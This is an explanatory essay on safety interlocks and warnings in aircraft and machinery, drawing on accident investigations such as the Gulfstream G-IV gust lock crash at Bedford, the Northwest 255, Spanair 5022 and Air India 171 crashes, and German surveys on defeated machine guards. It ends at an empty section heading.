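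The handle also turns a wheel under the cockpit pedestal. This wheel has stops that face matching stops on the wheels that the throttle levers turn. With the handle down, the throttles can move through their full 58 degrees. With the handle up, the stops should meet when the throttles reach about 6 degrees, where the engines produce too little thrust for significant acceleration.

Investigators tried this on nine G-IVs in service, and the throttles moved between 18.2 and 24.2 degrees, three to four times as far as intended. Rockwell Collins, which made the pedestal, calculated that the permitted variation in its parts could allow 23 degrees of movement, or 26 if mechanics used the wrong adjustment procedure, so wear does not seem to be the main reason. Gulfstream had adapted the system from earlier models, but made the G-IV's handle travel farther and changed the parts below the floor to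 suit. After the accident, the company confirmed that its detailed design did not meet its own 6-degree limit.

The interlock had another weakness. The hooks normally release once the handle has moved about 14 degrees from the locked position, but if hydraulic pressure or wind is pushing a control surface against its hook, the hook can stay engaged and the handle can hang partway down. Each degree the handle moves frees about one more degree of throttle. In one test, the throttles reached 41 degrees with every control still locked. On one aircraft, this gave more engine control movement than the Bedford crew normally used for takeoff.

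This can happen when pilots forget to release the lock before they start the engines, because the engines pressurize the hydraulic system. The stops depend on the position of the handle, even though the pilots' safety depends on that of the hooks. The same gap between commanded and actual position misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

The NTSB thinks it unlikely that the Bedford crew's handle was partway down when they began their takeoff, because the throttles hit the stops too early for that. The basic fault in the stops was enough by itself to let the crew begin the takeoff.

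### Forty-one seconds on the runway

The two pilots had flown the aircraft almost exclusively with each other for years. That night they started the engines with the gust lock on and did not check the controls afterwards. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of any of the five checklists due before takeoff. Another recorder held data from 176 takeoffs, including the last. The crew had made a complete control check before 2 of them and a partial check before 16. Before the other 158, they had not moved any of the three main controls through its full range.

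As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the message "RUDDER LIMIT" appeared because the rudder had pushed against its lock. The pilots discussed it briefly and carried on. Their manual said the message required no action, and the message was not designed to indicate a gust lock.

The table shows what followed. V1 is the highest speed at which a crew can decide to stop and still be sure of having enough room.

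| Seconds after brake release | Event | Speed (knots) | Runway left (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying advances the throttles | 9 | 6,811 |
| 9 | He engages the autothrottle | 44 | 6,442 |
| 13 | He remarks that he could not move the throttles further by hand | 65 | 6,113 |
| 24 | The other pilot calls V1 | 119 | 4,399 |
| 26 | The pilot flying first says that the lock is on | 129 | 3,898 |
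| 32 | One pilot cuts hydraulic power to the controls | 150 | 2,532 |
| 36 | Braking begins | 162 | 1,373 |
| 40 | The crew reduces engine power | 156 | 326 |
| 41 | The aircraft leaves the runway | 151 | 0 |

The throttles stopped after about half of their usual movement. The engine pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, levelled off at 1.42, below the roughly 1.7 this crew normally set. Neither pilot mentioned this at first. The pilot flying then engaged the autothrottle, which uses a motor to move the throttles to reach a chosen thrust, and the ratio rose briefly to about 1.6.

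The NTSB could not say why he did this, and called it extremely imprudent to continue after meeting such a restriction. The force of the autothrottle, perhaps with the pilot pushing too, probably broke a pin in the gust lock handle, which let the throttles move further. The added thrust may also have reassured the crew that they could still take off.

They then missed another clue when the control column stayed forward. Between 60 and 80 knots, the airflow normally lifts the elevators and moves the column back. This had happened on all 175 earlier takeoffs, and the manual required pilots to confirm it. But the crew were looking elsewhere, and under the standard procedure the pilot did not put a hand on the column until about 80 knots, when the movement should already have finished.

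When the pilot flying tried to raise the nose, he realized that the lock was on and said so seven times in 13 seconds. Neither pilot called for a rejected takeoff. Instead, one of them pulled a handle that shuts off hydraulic power to the controls. A relief pilot told investigators that some G-IV crews did this when they had forgotten to release the lock before starting the engines. Tests confirmed that the method worked on a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft. At 150 knots, however, the air pressing on the elevators would have increased the force needed to move the lock handle to about 189 pounds, more than most people could manage with one hand.

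The crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had started the rejected-takeoff procedure within 11 seconds of the first remark about the lock. They braked after 10 seconds but did not reduce power for another four, although the procedure required them to do both together. The NTSB notes that people may take 8 to 10 seconds to react to a sudden abnormal event. The aircraft went through the airport fence into a ravine and caught fire. All seven people on board survived the impact but could not get out.

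The throttle stops had far too weak an effect. If the throttles had stayed where they first met the stops, the aircraft would still have reached takeoff speed, about seven seconds later and 1,200 feet further along. The stops should have blocked the takeoff, but they acted only as a puzzling warning that the crew could push past. Stops at 6 degrees would most likely have prevented the accident, whatever the crew's checklist habits.

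### A warning that has to be a block

The U.S. certification rule for gust locks, 14 CFR 25.679, requires a lock that prevents normal use of the controls either to release automatically when the pilot moves the controls or to limit the aircraft's operation so that the pilot receives "unmistakable warning at the start of takeoff". The Code of Federal Regulations still had this wording in February 2026.

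The FAA reads the word "warning" in the rule as requiring a block. In an August 2014 letter to the NTSB, the agency defined an unmistakable warning as one that "physically limits the operation of the airplane to prevent an unsafe takeoff". It explained that pilots can ignore or mistake lights and sounds, as the Helios crew had done with their horn. Its examples included a lock that stops the throttles and a lock that holds the nose wheel at an angle, so that the aircraft tends to circle when the pilot adds power.

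Gulfstream argued that the G-IV complied in three ways. The lock restricted the pilots' controls, it limited the throttles, and its red handle stood next to the flap lever, where a pilot's hand would touch it. The NTSB answered that only the throttle limit met the FAA's definition. A pilot would notice the restricted controls only by trying to move them, and the crew had set the flaps that night without noticing the handle, whose red color is harder to see in the dark.

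This seems right. All three features would have helped a careful crew, but only a working throttle limit would have protected a crew that had forgotten the lock.

### Approval from drawings

The FAA certified the G-IV in April 1987. Gulfstream reviewed three engineering drawings to show that the gust lock complied with the rule, and the FAA accepted this method without requiring a test of the finished mechanism. When investigators asked for other evidence that the stops worked at 6 degrees, Gulfstream could not find any.

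A simple functional test would have exposed the fault by raising the handle, pushing the throttles forward and measuring how far they went. A drawing can specify 6 degrees without the parts achieving it, because the result depends on how several linked parts fit together. A drawing review may have seemed reasonable because the lock resembled those on earlier Gulfstreams, but the handle's travel and the parts below the floor had changed, and the G-IV's engines were more powerful.

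Normal flying was unlikely to reveal the fault either. A pilot who releases the gust lock never reaches the stops, and one who forgets should notice during the control check. The interlock therefore went untested for crews who had missed both steps, the only ones who needed it.

The FAA eventually required a gust lock retrofit in a 2017 directive, which covered 425 aircraft registered in the United States at an estimated $18,345 each. AIN's *U.S. GIV Owners Have 36 Months To Retrofit Gust Locks* (2017) reported an August 2020 deadline. The directive also required functional tests of the interlock during regular maintenance, so operators no longer have to assume that the stops still meet where they should.

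### How a takeoff configuration warning works

Mistakes other than a locked control can also make a takeoff unsafe. If the flaps and slats are retracted, for example, the aircraft may stall just after leaving the ground. A takeoff configuration warning is meant to catch this. When the FAA made the warning mandatory for new transport designs in 1978, it described it as a backup for the checklist, especially when something interrupts the crew.

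The FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993), guidance for manufacturers, lists the settings that the system must sense: the flaps and slats, the spoilers and speed brakes (which reduce lift or add drag), and the trim that sets the balance between nose-up and nose-down. On some aircraft, the system also senses the rudder trim, the parking brake, or a mismatch between the flap lever and the setting entered in the flight computer, according to *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems (TOCWS)*.

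The system starts checking these settings when throttle position, engine power or both, depending on the aircraft, suggest that the crew is starting a takeoff. If the aircraft is on the ground and any setting is out of range, the crew hears a horn or recorded voice early in the takeoff run, when stopping is still easy. The federal rule *Takeoff warning system* requires the sound to continue until the crew corrects the setting, stops the takeoff, raises the nose or switches the warning off.

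The basic alert means only that the crew should stop. Many systems do not indicate which setting is wrong, although the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 series had a voice that called out "flaps".

Arming the system by engine power also causes false alarms. To save fuel, some crews taxi with one engine shut down, so the other needs more power to move the aircraft. If the system monitors only the running engine, the alarm can sound while the crew is taxiing with the flaps still up. The FAA warns that repeated false alarms may tempt crews to deactivate the system. Crews can silence it by pulling its circuit breaker, but this also prevents any later warnings.

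### Northwest 255 and the missing power

On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9* reports that the crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground, and that a four-year-old girl was the only survivor of the flight. Neither pilot had read out the taxi checklist, which included the flaps. The stall warnings sounded, but the takeoff warning did not.

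Investigators found that the warning unit had no electrical power. Its power came from one of the aircraft's main circuits, called a bus, through a circuit breaker labelled P-40. The NTSB ruled out a bus failure because it would have disabled many lights and gauges, set off other warnings and affected the flight data recorder. The interruption must therefore have occurred at the breaker.

Investigators could not determine whether the breaker had tripped, someone had pulled it, or it had looked normal while failing to pass current. The NTSB found no malfunction in it. The warning system had apparently worked earlier that day, because a pilot riding in the cockpit told investigators he had heard it call "flaps, flaps" while the aircraft taxied in at Saginaw (Flight Safety Foundation, 1989).

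The manufacturer thought the crew might have disconnected the warning. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported the company's claim that the same pilots may have pulled a similar breaker on another MD-80 two days before the crash. If they did, that would make a deliberate disconnection at Detroit more likely but would not prove it.

There was also evidence for a faulty breaker. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that the manufacturer had warned airlines in the early 1980s that breakers of this type were unreliable. The Detroit Free Press reported that Northwest replaced the breakers for this system across its MD-80 fleet and found three defective ones. An airline official also testified that 69 of the 71 breakers recovered from the wreck dated from the period of known problems. This is weak evidence that P-40 failed, because most of an aircraft's breakers probably date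 from about the same time.

The crew also had no indication that the warning was not working. The MD-82 had a light to show a failed warning unit, but it did not come on when the unit lost its input power. It did come on in the training simulators, so pilots could reasonably have taken an unlit light to mean that the system had power. The NTSB recommended changing the aircraft so that the light would come on. This change would have made the aircraft match the design originally certified, according to *MD82, Detroit MI USA, 1987*.

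### Spanair 5022 and the unexplained silence

Twenty-one years later, on August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed at Madrid in much the same way, again with no takeoff warning, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had abandoned an earlier departure because the outside air temperature probe was reading much too high. According to Lacagnina (2012), they returned to the ramp, left again after an hour's delay, and skipped checklist items that would have revealed that the flaps and slats were retracted.

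The overheated probe may be a clue to why the takeoff warning failed. On this aircraft, relay R2-5 signals whether the plane is on the ground or in the air. In flight, it allows the probe's heater to run and keeps the takeoff warning off. If the relay stuck in its flight position, it would cause both faults. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, covers both the relay and the heater circuit. But the commission could not reliably establish why the warning had failed, according to Aviation Safety Network.

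This kind of failure had happened the year before, when an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and its crew survived. CIAIAC found that an open circuit breaker had left the aircraft's systems in flight mode since maintenance the previous night, so the takeoff warning could not sound. The crew had trouble finding the breaker because the white band exposed when it trips had turned grey from frequent use. At Madrid, the investigators had no direct evidence comparable to the open breaker.

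COPAC, Spain's official college of commercial pilots, argued in its *Revisión Independiente* (2012) that parts of the final report on the Spanair crash led readers to misinterpret the report's conclusions.

### Testing the warning before flight

At the time of the crash, Northwest required pilots to test the takeoff warning only when they first took over an aircraft. The crew had presumably done so in Minneapolis that morning and did not have to repeat the test in Detroit. AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents* says the FAA required a test before every takeoff after the crash.

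By contrast, Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems before each* reports that the manufacturer only recommended a test before each flight, and that Spanair did not follow the recommendation. Both accounts could be right, because an FAA requirement would not automatically have applied to a Spanish airline. If so, Spanair had received the main lesson of the Detroit crash only as a recommendation.

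How often crews test the system greatly affects their chance of taking off with it broken. The FAA estimates that simple alerting systems typically fail no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours. Suppose a system fails silently at that rate on an aircraft that makes eight one-hour flights a day. If the crew tests it only before the first flight, it will not be working at about one takeoff in 290. If they test it before every flight, they will miss only a failure in the few minutes between the test and the takeoff. Even then, the test may miss an intermittent fault, as could have happened at Madrid.

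The test should cover the sensors as well as the horn. For example, a pilot can move the throttles forward before starting the engines, with the flaps still up, and listen for the warning.

Beyond repeated tests, the FAA's 1993 guidance calls for manufacturers to show that each sensor, the logic and the sound all work. The cockpit should also show immediately if the system fails or loses power, which would have helped the Detroit crew. An airline may not dispatch an aircraft with a takeoff warning it knows is broken. The FAA still listed the guidance as active in early 2026, but it is not mandatory, and older designs do not have to follow it.

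### Why wrong flaps bring a warning and locked controls a block

The Bedford accident suggests a way to improve on warning sounds, which can fail or confuse a crew. Designers could limit the throttles whenever the flaps are set wrong, in the way the gust lock was supposed to. A false block at the start of the runway would delay the flight by a few minutes while someone found the faulty sensor. That delay is minor, especially since airlines already have to repair a broken warning system before departure.

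False signals quickly become more dangerous as the aircraft gains speed. If one cut the engines near V1, an aircraft that was fit to fly could overrun the runway. Just after V1 it would be worse, because the crew might not have enough runway to stop or enough thrust to take off. A false warning is less dangerous because the pilots can disregard it, but it may still frighten them into stopping. The FAA therefore says that false warnings during takeoff should be improbable, and allows designers to suppress the warning late in the run. Vibration might disturb a sensor at that point, and the crew could not tell from the alert alone whether the problem was real.

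Suppressing the warning has a drawback too, because a real error that first appears late in the run will produce no sound. But wrong flaps are normally wrong from the moment the pilot advances the throttles, so a working system can warn the crew while the aircraft is still slow. The case against stopping late is also weaker if the aircraft cannot fly. At Bedford, the crew should have stopped even after V1, and for several seconds they still had room to do so.

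A flap interlock that acted only at low speed would answer part of this objection, but it would still need to detect that the aircraft was on the ground. Pilots never need takeoff power with the gust lock on, but they routinely need high power with the flaps up, for example when climbing. If the ground sensor wrongly indicated "ground" during a climb and the speed signal also failed, the interlock could cut thrust. The gust lock's stops avoid this danger because they depend only on a handle that pilots lower before they fly.

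A flap interlock might not have saved the two MD-82s. Designers would probably make it fail open, leaving the throttles free if it lost power, so that a fault in flight would not restrict the engines. In that case, the dead breaker at Detroit would have disabled the interlock as well as the warning. If a stuck relay silenced the warning at Madrid, it could have kept the interlock from engaging too.

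A warning early in the takeoff run therefore seems the better choice for flaps, provided that the crew tests it before every flight and the cockpit shows when it has lost power. A mechanical block is worth having for a gust lock because a false block is unlikely in flight and no pilot has a reason to override it on the runway. The block only has to stop the throttles at the position shown in the drawing.

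## Locks on aircraft controls used in flight

The gust lock is a fairly easy case because no pilot needs it engaged in flight. Other controls are harder to protect, because the same action can be fatal in one phase of flight and necessary in another. A lock on such a control must either sense the phase of flight or leave the decision to the crew.

The landing gear lever on many airliners has a phase-dependent interlock. Raising the lever on the ground could drop the aircraft onto its belly, so a small bolt holds the lever down. At takeoff, the gear legs extend as the weight comes off them. A sensor detects this, and an electromagnet withdraws the bolt. If the sensor fails, the crew can press an override button beside the lever. A false block is only a nuisance because the aircraft still flies with its wheels down and the crew has time to find the button.

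Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards. People have died both when a reverser opened in flight and when one opened too late on the runway.

### Lauda Air 004

On May 26, 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 left Bangkok for Vienna. About six minutes after takeoff, a light indicated a fault in the left engine's reverser system. The crew read in their handbook that further failures might deploy the reverser in flight and that they should expect it to work normally after landing. The handbook listed no action to take in response to the fault. About nine minutes later, at roughly 24,700 feet, the left reverser deployed. The aircraft rolled, dived and broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

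The 767 had an interlock to prevent its thrust reversers from deploying in flight. Hydraulic pressure could reach a reverser only through an isolation valve, which normally opened when the aircraft was on the ground and a pilot had raised the reverse lever. A second valve then directed the pressure to open or close the reverser.

But the isolation valve also opened in flight if sensors detected that a reverser had drifted from its closed position, so that pressure could push the reverser shut. This removed one of the two barriers when the system already had a fault. Tests after the accident showed that debris in the second valve could then send the pressure to the wrong side. The Thai investigators could not establish whether that had happened, and never identified the specific cause of the deployment.

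The designers had also relied on the crew to cope if a reverser opened in flight. The certification rules required the aircraft to remain controllable in that case, and the manufacturer had tested this at low speed with the engine at idle. At climb speed and high thrust, the reversed flow disturbed the air over the wing and removed about a quarter of the lift. Simulations indicated that the pilots would have had only a few seconds to apply nearly full opposite controls.

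Boeing added another lock to the shaft that links the reverser's actuators. The lock works independently of the two valves, so a valve fault alone can no longer open the reverser. The FAA made the lock mandatory on the 767 and later required similar changes on other Boeing models.

### Lufthansa 2904

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had been told to expect wind shear and a crosswind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual and touched down on the right wheels first. But the wind had shifted and was partly behind them, and the left wheels touched the runway nine seconds after the right.

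The A320's computers used these conditions to decide that the aircraft had landed:

| Device | What the computers had to sense |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, which remove lift so that the wheels press on the runway | A load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main gear leg, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | A load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main gear leg |

The aircraft could not meet the load condition with one landing-gear leg in the air. It did not meet the wheel-speed condition either, because the left wheels were off the ground and the right ones were sliding on a film of water. The pilots had no way to override the logic. By the time the left leg touched down, the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway, including about 750 metres after the first touchdown. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that. The aircraft left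 the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, including not abandoning the landing, but they also listed the design features that limited the use of the brakes. Airbus reportedly lowered the load needed on each landing gear leg to about 2 tonnes for Lufthansa's aircraft. Lufthansa's pilots also needed better guidance on how much speed to add for wind, since every extra knot lengthened the landing.

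### Trading one error for the other

Suppose two sensors detect whether an aircraft is on the ground. Each wrongly indicates "ground" on one flight in 10,000, and wrongly indicates "air" on one landing in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| Rule for releasing the reversers | Released in flight | Withheld on landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor indicates ground | About 1 flight in 5,000 | 1 landing in 1 million |
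| Both sensors indicate ground | 1 flight in 100 million | About 1 landing in 500 |
| Two of three sensors indicate ground | About 1 flight in 33 million | About 1 landing in 333,000 |

Requiring both sensors, rather than either one, to release the lock makes a release in flight 20,000 times rarer and a false block on landing 2,000 times more common. These numbers are invented, but any pair of imperfect sensors has the same kind of trade-off. Adding a third sensor keeps both errors rare but requires more parts and maintenance.

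More sensors would not have helped at Warsaw, however, because those on the left leg correctly detected that it was in the air. The definition of "landed" was at fault because it did not allow for an aircraft rolling along a wet runway on one leg. A lower load threshold helps once the second leg touches, but it also makes the system more likely to register a brief contact as a landing. If the aircraft then bounced with its spoilers up, it could drop back hard.

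How strict the lock should be depends on the device. Manufacturers' standard calculations of stopping distance on a dry runway leave out reversers, so losing them on landing is usually tolerable, while an open reverser at climb speed may not be survivable. This favours a strict condition for reversers. Spoilers matter more for stopping because they reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on the wheels, which the brakes need to grip well. That is a good reason to release them on either of two signs of landing. But spoilers are dangerous in flight too. In 1970, an Air Canada DC-8 was about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto when its first officer deployed them by mistake, and all 109 people on board died.

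### SpaceShipTwo and the unprotected lever

SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built for Virgin Galactic, had twin tail booms that could pivot upwards to slow and steady it as it fell back into the atmosphere. This raised position was called the feather. Locks held the booms down during the climb, and the designers relied on the crew to release them in the right phase of flight. The copilot had to unlock the booms at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), and a separate control would raise them later.

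The crew needed the feather only on the way down, but unlocking it during the climb let them find out whether the locks had jammed while they could still shut down the rocket and glide home. If the locks had jammed, the crew would have had no safe way to return from full height. If the locks had not opened by Mach 1.8, the crew had to abort.

Near the speed of sound, the air pushes SpaceShipTwo's tail upwards with more force than the actuators can resist, and only the locks hold it down. On October 31, 2014, the copilot unlocked the tail at about Mach 0.8, seconds after the rocket fired. Nobody commanded the tail to move, but the air forced it up and the vehicle broke apart. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

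Nothing prevented the copilot from unlocking the feather too early. The NTSB concluded that Scaled Composites had failed to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. The company's hazard analysis covered mechanical faults that could move the feather, but assumed that pilots would operate the locks correctly. The copilot was performing several tasks from memory in a few seconds, under vibration and acceleration that he had not felt recently and that the simulator did not reproduce. The NTSB also found little evidence that the company had made clear to its pilots that unlocking too early would be catastrophic.

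Virgin Galactic's next vehicle had a device to prevent the crew from unlocking at the wrong time. If the device sticks, the locks stay closed when the crew needs them open. The existing procedure already covered this failure, because the crew would abort if the locks had not opened by Mach 1.8, whether the cause was a jammed lock or a faulty interlock. The case for a block is therefore much stronger here than for most flight controls, since a false block would mean only an aborted test flight, provided the crew noticed it in time.

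### Switches that a pilot must lift

An airliner's fuel control switches present the same problem, but manufacturers have mostly solved it with a simpler lock that doesn't sense the phase of flight. Each engine has a switch with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. On the Boeing 787, the pilot must lift the switch to move it from one position to the other, and India TV's *Air India fuel switch cutoff incident* describes this as a measure to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. A raised stop between the positions keeps the switch in place if someone bumps it.

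Accidental fuel shutoffs happen where the controls allow them. FAA's *SAIB AIR-21-13* (2021) concerns a floor-mounted fuel lever in some Airbus helicopters. In 2018, this lever was moved by accident and stopped the engine of a sightseeing helicopter over New York, and five passengers died in the East River. Airbus later modified the design. The FAA also issued a directive for the Pacific Aerospace 750XL, whose fuel and flap levers were so close together that a pilot working the flaps could shut off the fuel.

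A lift-to-move lock prevents a knock from moving a switch, but it is a poor defence against a pilot who lifts the wrong switch by mistake. In June 1987, the captain of a Delta Air Lines 767 climbing out of Los Angeles cut off the fuel to both engines while trying to operate a different engine control. The crew restarted them several hundred feet above the Pacific. The lock also cannot stop someone who moves the switch deliberately.

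The lock can also be missing without anyone noticing. In December 2018, the FAA issued an information bulletin, *NM 18 33*, after operators of Boeing 737s reported switches installed with the locking feature disengaged, so that a pilot could move a switch without lifting it. The bulletin covered many other Boeing models, including the 787, but the FAA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that called for a mandatory directive.

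### Air India 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787-8 crashed into buildings just after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) gives this sequence from the flight recorder and the radio:

| Seconds after liftoff | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots, and immediately afterwards both fuel switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, about one second apart |
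| 8 | Both engines are below idle speed, and an emergency turbine begins to supply hydraulic power |
| 13 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 17 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
| 26 | A pilot transmits a Mayday call |
| 32 | The recording stops |

On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The report does not identify the speakers. Both engines relit after the switches returned to RUN. Engine 1 had begun to recover, but the core of engine 2 was still losing speed. Investigators found both switches set to RUN in the wreckage.

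The crashed aircraft's fuel switches had a locking feature similar to the one described in the 2018 bulletin. Air India told investigators that it had not carried out the suggested inspections because the bulletin was advisory. Mechanics had replaced the aircraft's throttle control module in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a defect in the switches since 2023. These facts don't establish whether the locks were working when the aircraft crashed.

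The preliminary report assigns no cause, and India's Ministry of Civil Aviation told parliament in *Report of AAIB* (2025) that it "does not contain any conclusion". A month after the crash, the FAA repeated to other aviation authorities that it did not consider the lock design unsafe on any Boeing model, according to a Reuters report in Shepparton News.

Later examinations have found no defect, but one result was attributed to the wrong aircraft. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026) notes that Air India inspected the locks on its 787 and 737 fleets after the crash and found no problems. In July 2026, the government announced that Boeing had found no abnormality in a fuel switch. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) attributed that result to the crashed aircraft, but Rediff's *Boeing finds no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026)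 shows that the minister was answering a question about a different 787, which Air India had grounded that February. Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026) identifies the grounded aircraft as VT-ANX; the aircraft that crashed was VT-ANB. When the government announced the result, Boeing was still inspecting the grounded aircraft's complete thrust control module.

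In the February case, the pilots twice found while starting the engines in London that the left fuel control switch did not stay latched in RUN under light pressure. It latched on the third attempt, and the flight to Bengaluru was uneventful. Patel (2026) reports in *No issue found with Air India Dreamliner fuel control switches, says DGCA* that India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, found the lock fully seated. The switch held when inspectors applied full force parallel to its base plate, but moved easily to CUTOFF when they pushed it in the wrong direction. The regulator attributed this to the angle of the plate and said it was not a defect if pilots used the switch correctly.

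Mark Martin, an aviation consultant quoted in Mint's *DGCA rules out glitch in Air India Dreamliner*, objected that a lock should hold against force from any direction. This is a good objection to the regulator's reasoning, because a guard against accidental contact has to work when someone touches the switch carelessly. It is little reassurance that the switch holds under the approved procedure. The tests also did not involve the crashed aircraft, and they do not show what moved its switches.

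The final report was not public as of late November 2026. *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the government told India's Supreme Court on November 18 that the investigation was nearly finished. The government had earlier promised the court a draft by early October. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported after the hearing that no publication date had been set. A pilots' federation has asked investigators to examine an electrical and fire incident on the same aircraft in January 2022, but says it is not claiming that the incident caused the crash.

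### Blocking fuel cutoff near the ground

An interlock could keep the fuel on whenever an airliner flies below a certain height, such as 400 feet. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute, the interlock would stay active for about 12 seconds after takeoff. It would become active again during the approach to landing.

A lock on the fuel shutoff controls could prevent pilots from cutting off fuel during an engine fire. After finding that some fuel shutoff valves could fail unnoticed, the FAA warned in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company* (2014) that being unable to stop the fuel could, in certain fires, lead to an uncontrollable fire and the failure of the wing. In such a fire, a lock that wrongly blocked the shutoff could do as much harm as the mistaken shutoff it was meant to prevent.

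The objection is weaker for those 12 seconds, though. Airlines commonly instruct pilots to fly the aircraft first and wait until they reach a safe height, often 400 feet, before shutting down an engine. Boeing aircraft also have a separate fire handle for each engine that shuts off its fuel. The handle normally stays locked until the system detects a fire, but a pilot can override the lock. The crew could therefore still cut fuel to a burning engine if the ordinary switch were blocked.

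A block that failed to release would be more serious. After an emergency landing, the crew must shut down the engines before passengers can leave safely, and a damaged height sensor could keep the block in place. The crew of Qantas flight 32 had a similar problem in 2010, although no interlock was involved. An engine on their Airbus A380 burst and cut wiring in the wing, and after landing in Singapore they could not shut down another engine. It ran for about three hours while fuel leaked from the aircraft.

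A height limit would also miss some of the errors it was meant to prevent. The Delta captain cut off his engines at well over 1,000 feet. A higher limit would cover that case, but it would also extend into the part of the climb where crews need to shut down a burning engine.

A narrower rule would let the crew shut down either engine in flight, but not the last one producing thrust. A fire usually affects one engine, so the rule would seldom interfere with fighting it. The rule would have to permit a restart, because the Boeing procedure for losing both engines starts with the crew moving both switches to CUTOFF and then back to RUN. If the system wrongly sensed that a failed engine was still producing thrust, it could block that restart while the aircraft was already gliding.

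This rule needs logic that compares the two engines, which creates another risk. Designers normally keep the engines' controls separate so that one fault cannot affect both. A shared interlock would connect them on every flight to guard against an extremely rare event.

Whether any of these blocks would have helped at Ahmedabad depends on why the switches moved. If someone bumped them, a stronger lock would have been enough, and the crew could still have cut off the fuel when needed. A pilot acting deliberately could have cut it off with the fire handles instead. If the fault was electrical, the interlock would have had to act between the fault and the fuel valves. It makes sense to wait for the investigators' answer before adding a block to every airliner, but airlines can already check that each switch stays in RUN unless a pilot lifts it, even when pushed from an awkward angle.

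## Bypasses, defeated interlocks and overrides

People can disable almost any interlock, and in factories they often do. A technician may bypass one, with permission, to repair it, while a worker may defeat one to finish a job faster.

### The figure of 37 percent

Safety literature often claims that about 37 percent of the protective devices on German machines have been defeated. The figure comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the country's accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is now called DGUV. The study used two questionnaires, and the 37 percent comes entirely from the first.

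In spring and summer 2004, 940 people filled in that questionnaire. About 65 percent were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other company staff on training courses. The form, which DGUV reprints in an appendix, asked them to estimate, without requiring a count, what percentage of protective devices on machines people had defeated permanently and what percentage temporarily. The average estimates were 14.11 and 22.72 percent, which add up to just under 37 percent.

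The figure therefore counts devices, and it is an average of opinions that varied widely. The standard deviation of the answers about permanent defeat was 14.54 percentage points, which is larger than the average answer. Company safety specialists, who probably know their own machines best, put the total at about 32 percent. The share defeated at any one moment would also be lower than 37 percent, because a temporarily defeated device works part of the time.

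The researchers also used a second form to collect details of 202 machines, but these details cannot confirm the estimate. According to DGUV, inspectors used this form only when they found a defeated device or someone told them about one, so the sample left out machines with intact devices. People completed only about 31 percent of the forms on site and the rest afterwards.

Later accounts differ on what the 37 percent refers to. A DGUV press release said that at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines were affected. Pilz (2011) wrote of almost 37 percent of the metalworking machinery "examined", as if inspectors had measured it. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) correctly applied the figure to devices. The difference can be large. If every machine had three devices and people defeated 37 percent of the devices at random, about 75 percent of machines would have at least one defeated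 device.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

The insurers' research institute ran another survey between 2020 and 2022, this time covering machines in all industries. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards temporarily on 17.2 percent of machines and permanently on 10 percent, or 27.2 percent in total.

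This does not show a fall from 37 percent, because the unit and the industries had both changed. The institute also recruited respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. A separate question, which asked whether people defeat safeguards on more or fewer machines than ten years earlier, gives slightly better evidence of a decline: 57.3 percent of respondents thought fewer, and 18.5 percent thought more.

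The metalworking figure would be the most useful comparison, but it differs between the two editions of the survey. It is 39.6 percent for wood and metal companies in the English edition and 29.6 percent in the German one, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. One is presumably a misprint. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, still called the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject. A better estimate would require unannounced inspections of a random sample of machines.

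Estimates of the resulting accidents are weaker still. The respondents in 2004 attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated devices, but this was again opinion, because the insurers' accident statistics did not record defeat as a cause. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) repeats this estimate as an assumption of safety experts and adds that these accidents happen "solely" because of defeat. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) mentions about 10,000 injuries a year. Accidents had happened at 27 of the 202 machines in the 2006 study, but the researchers warned that defeat was not necessarily the only cause, and they had no machines with intact devices for comparison.

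### Reasons for defeating a guard

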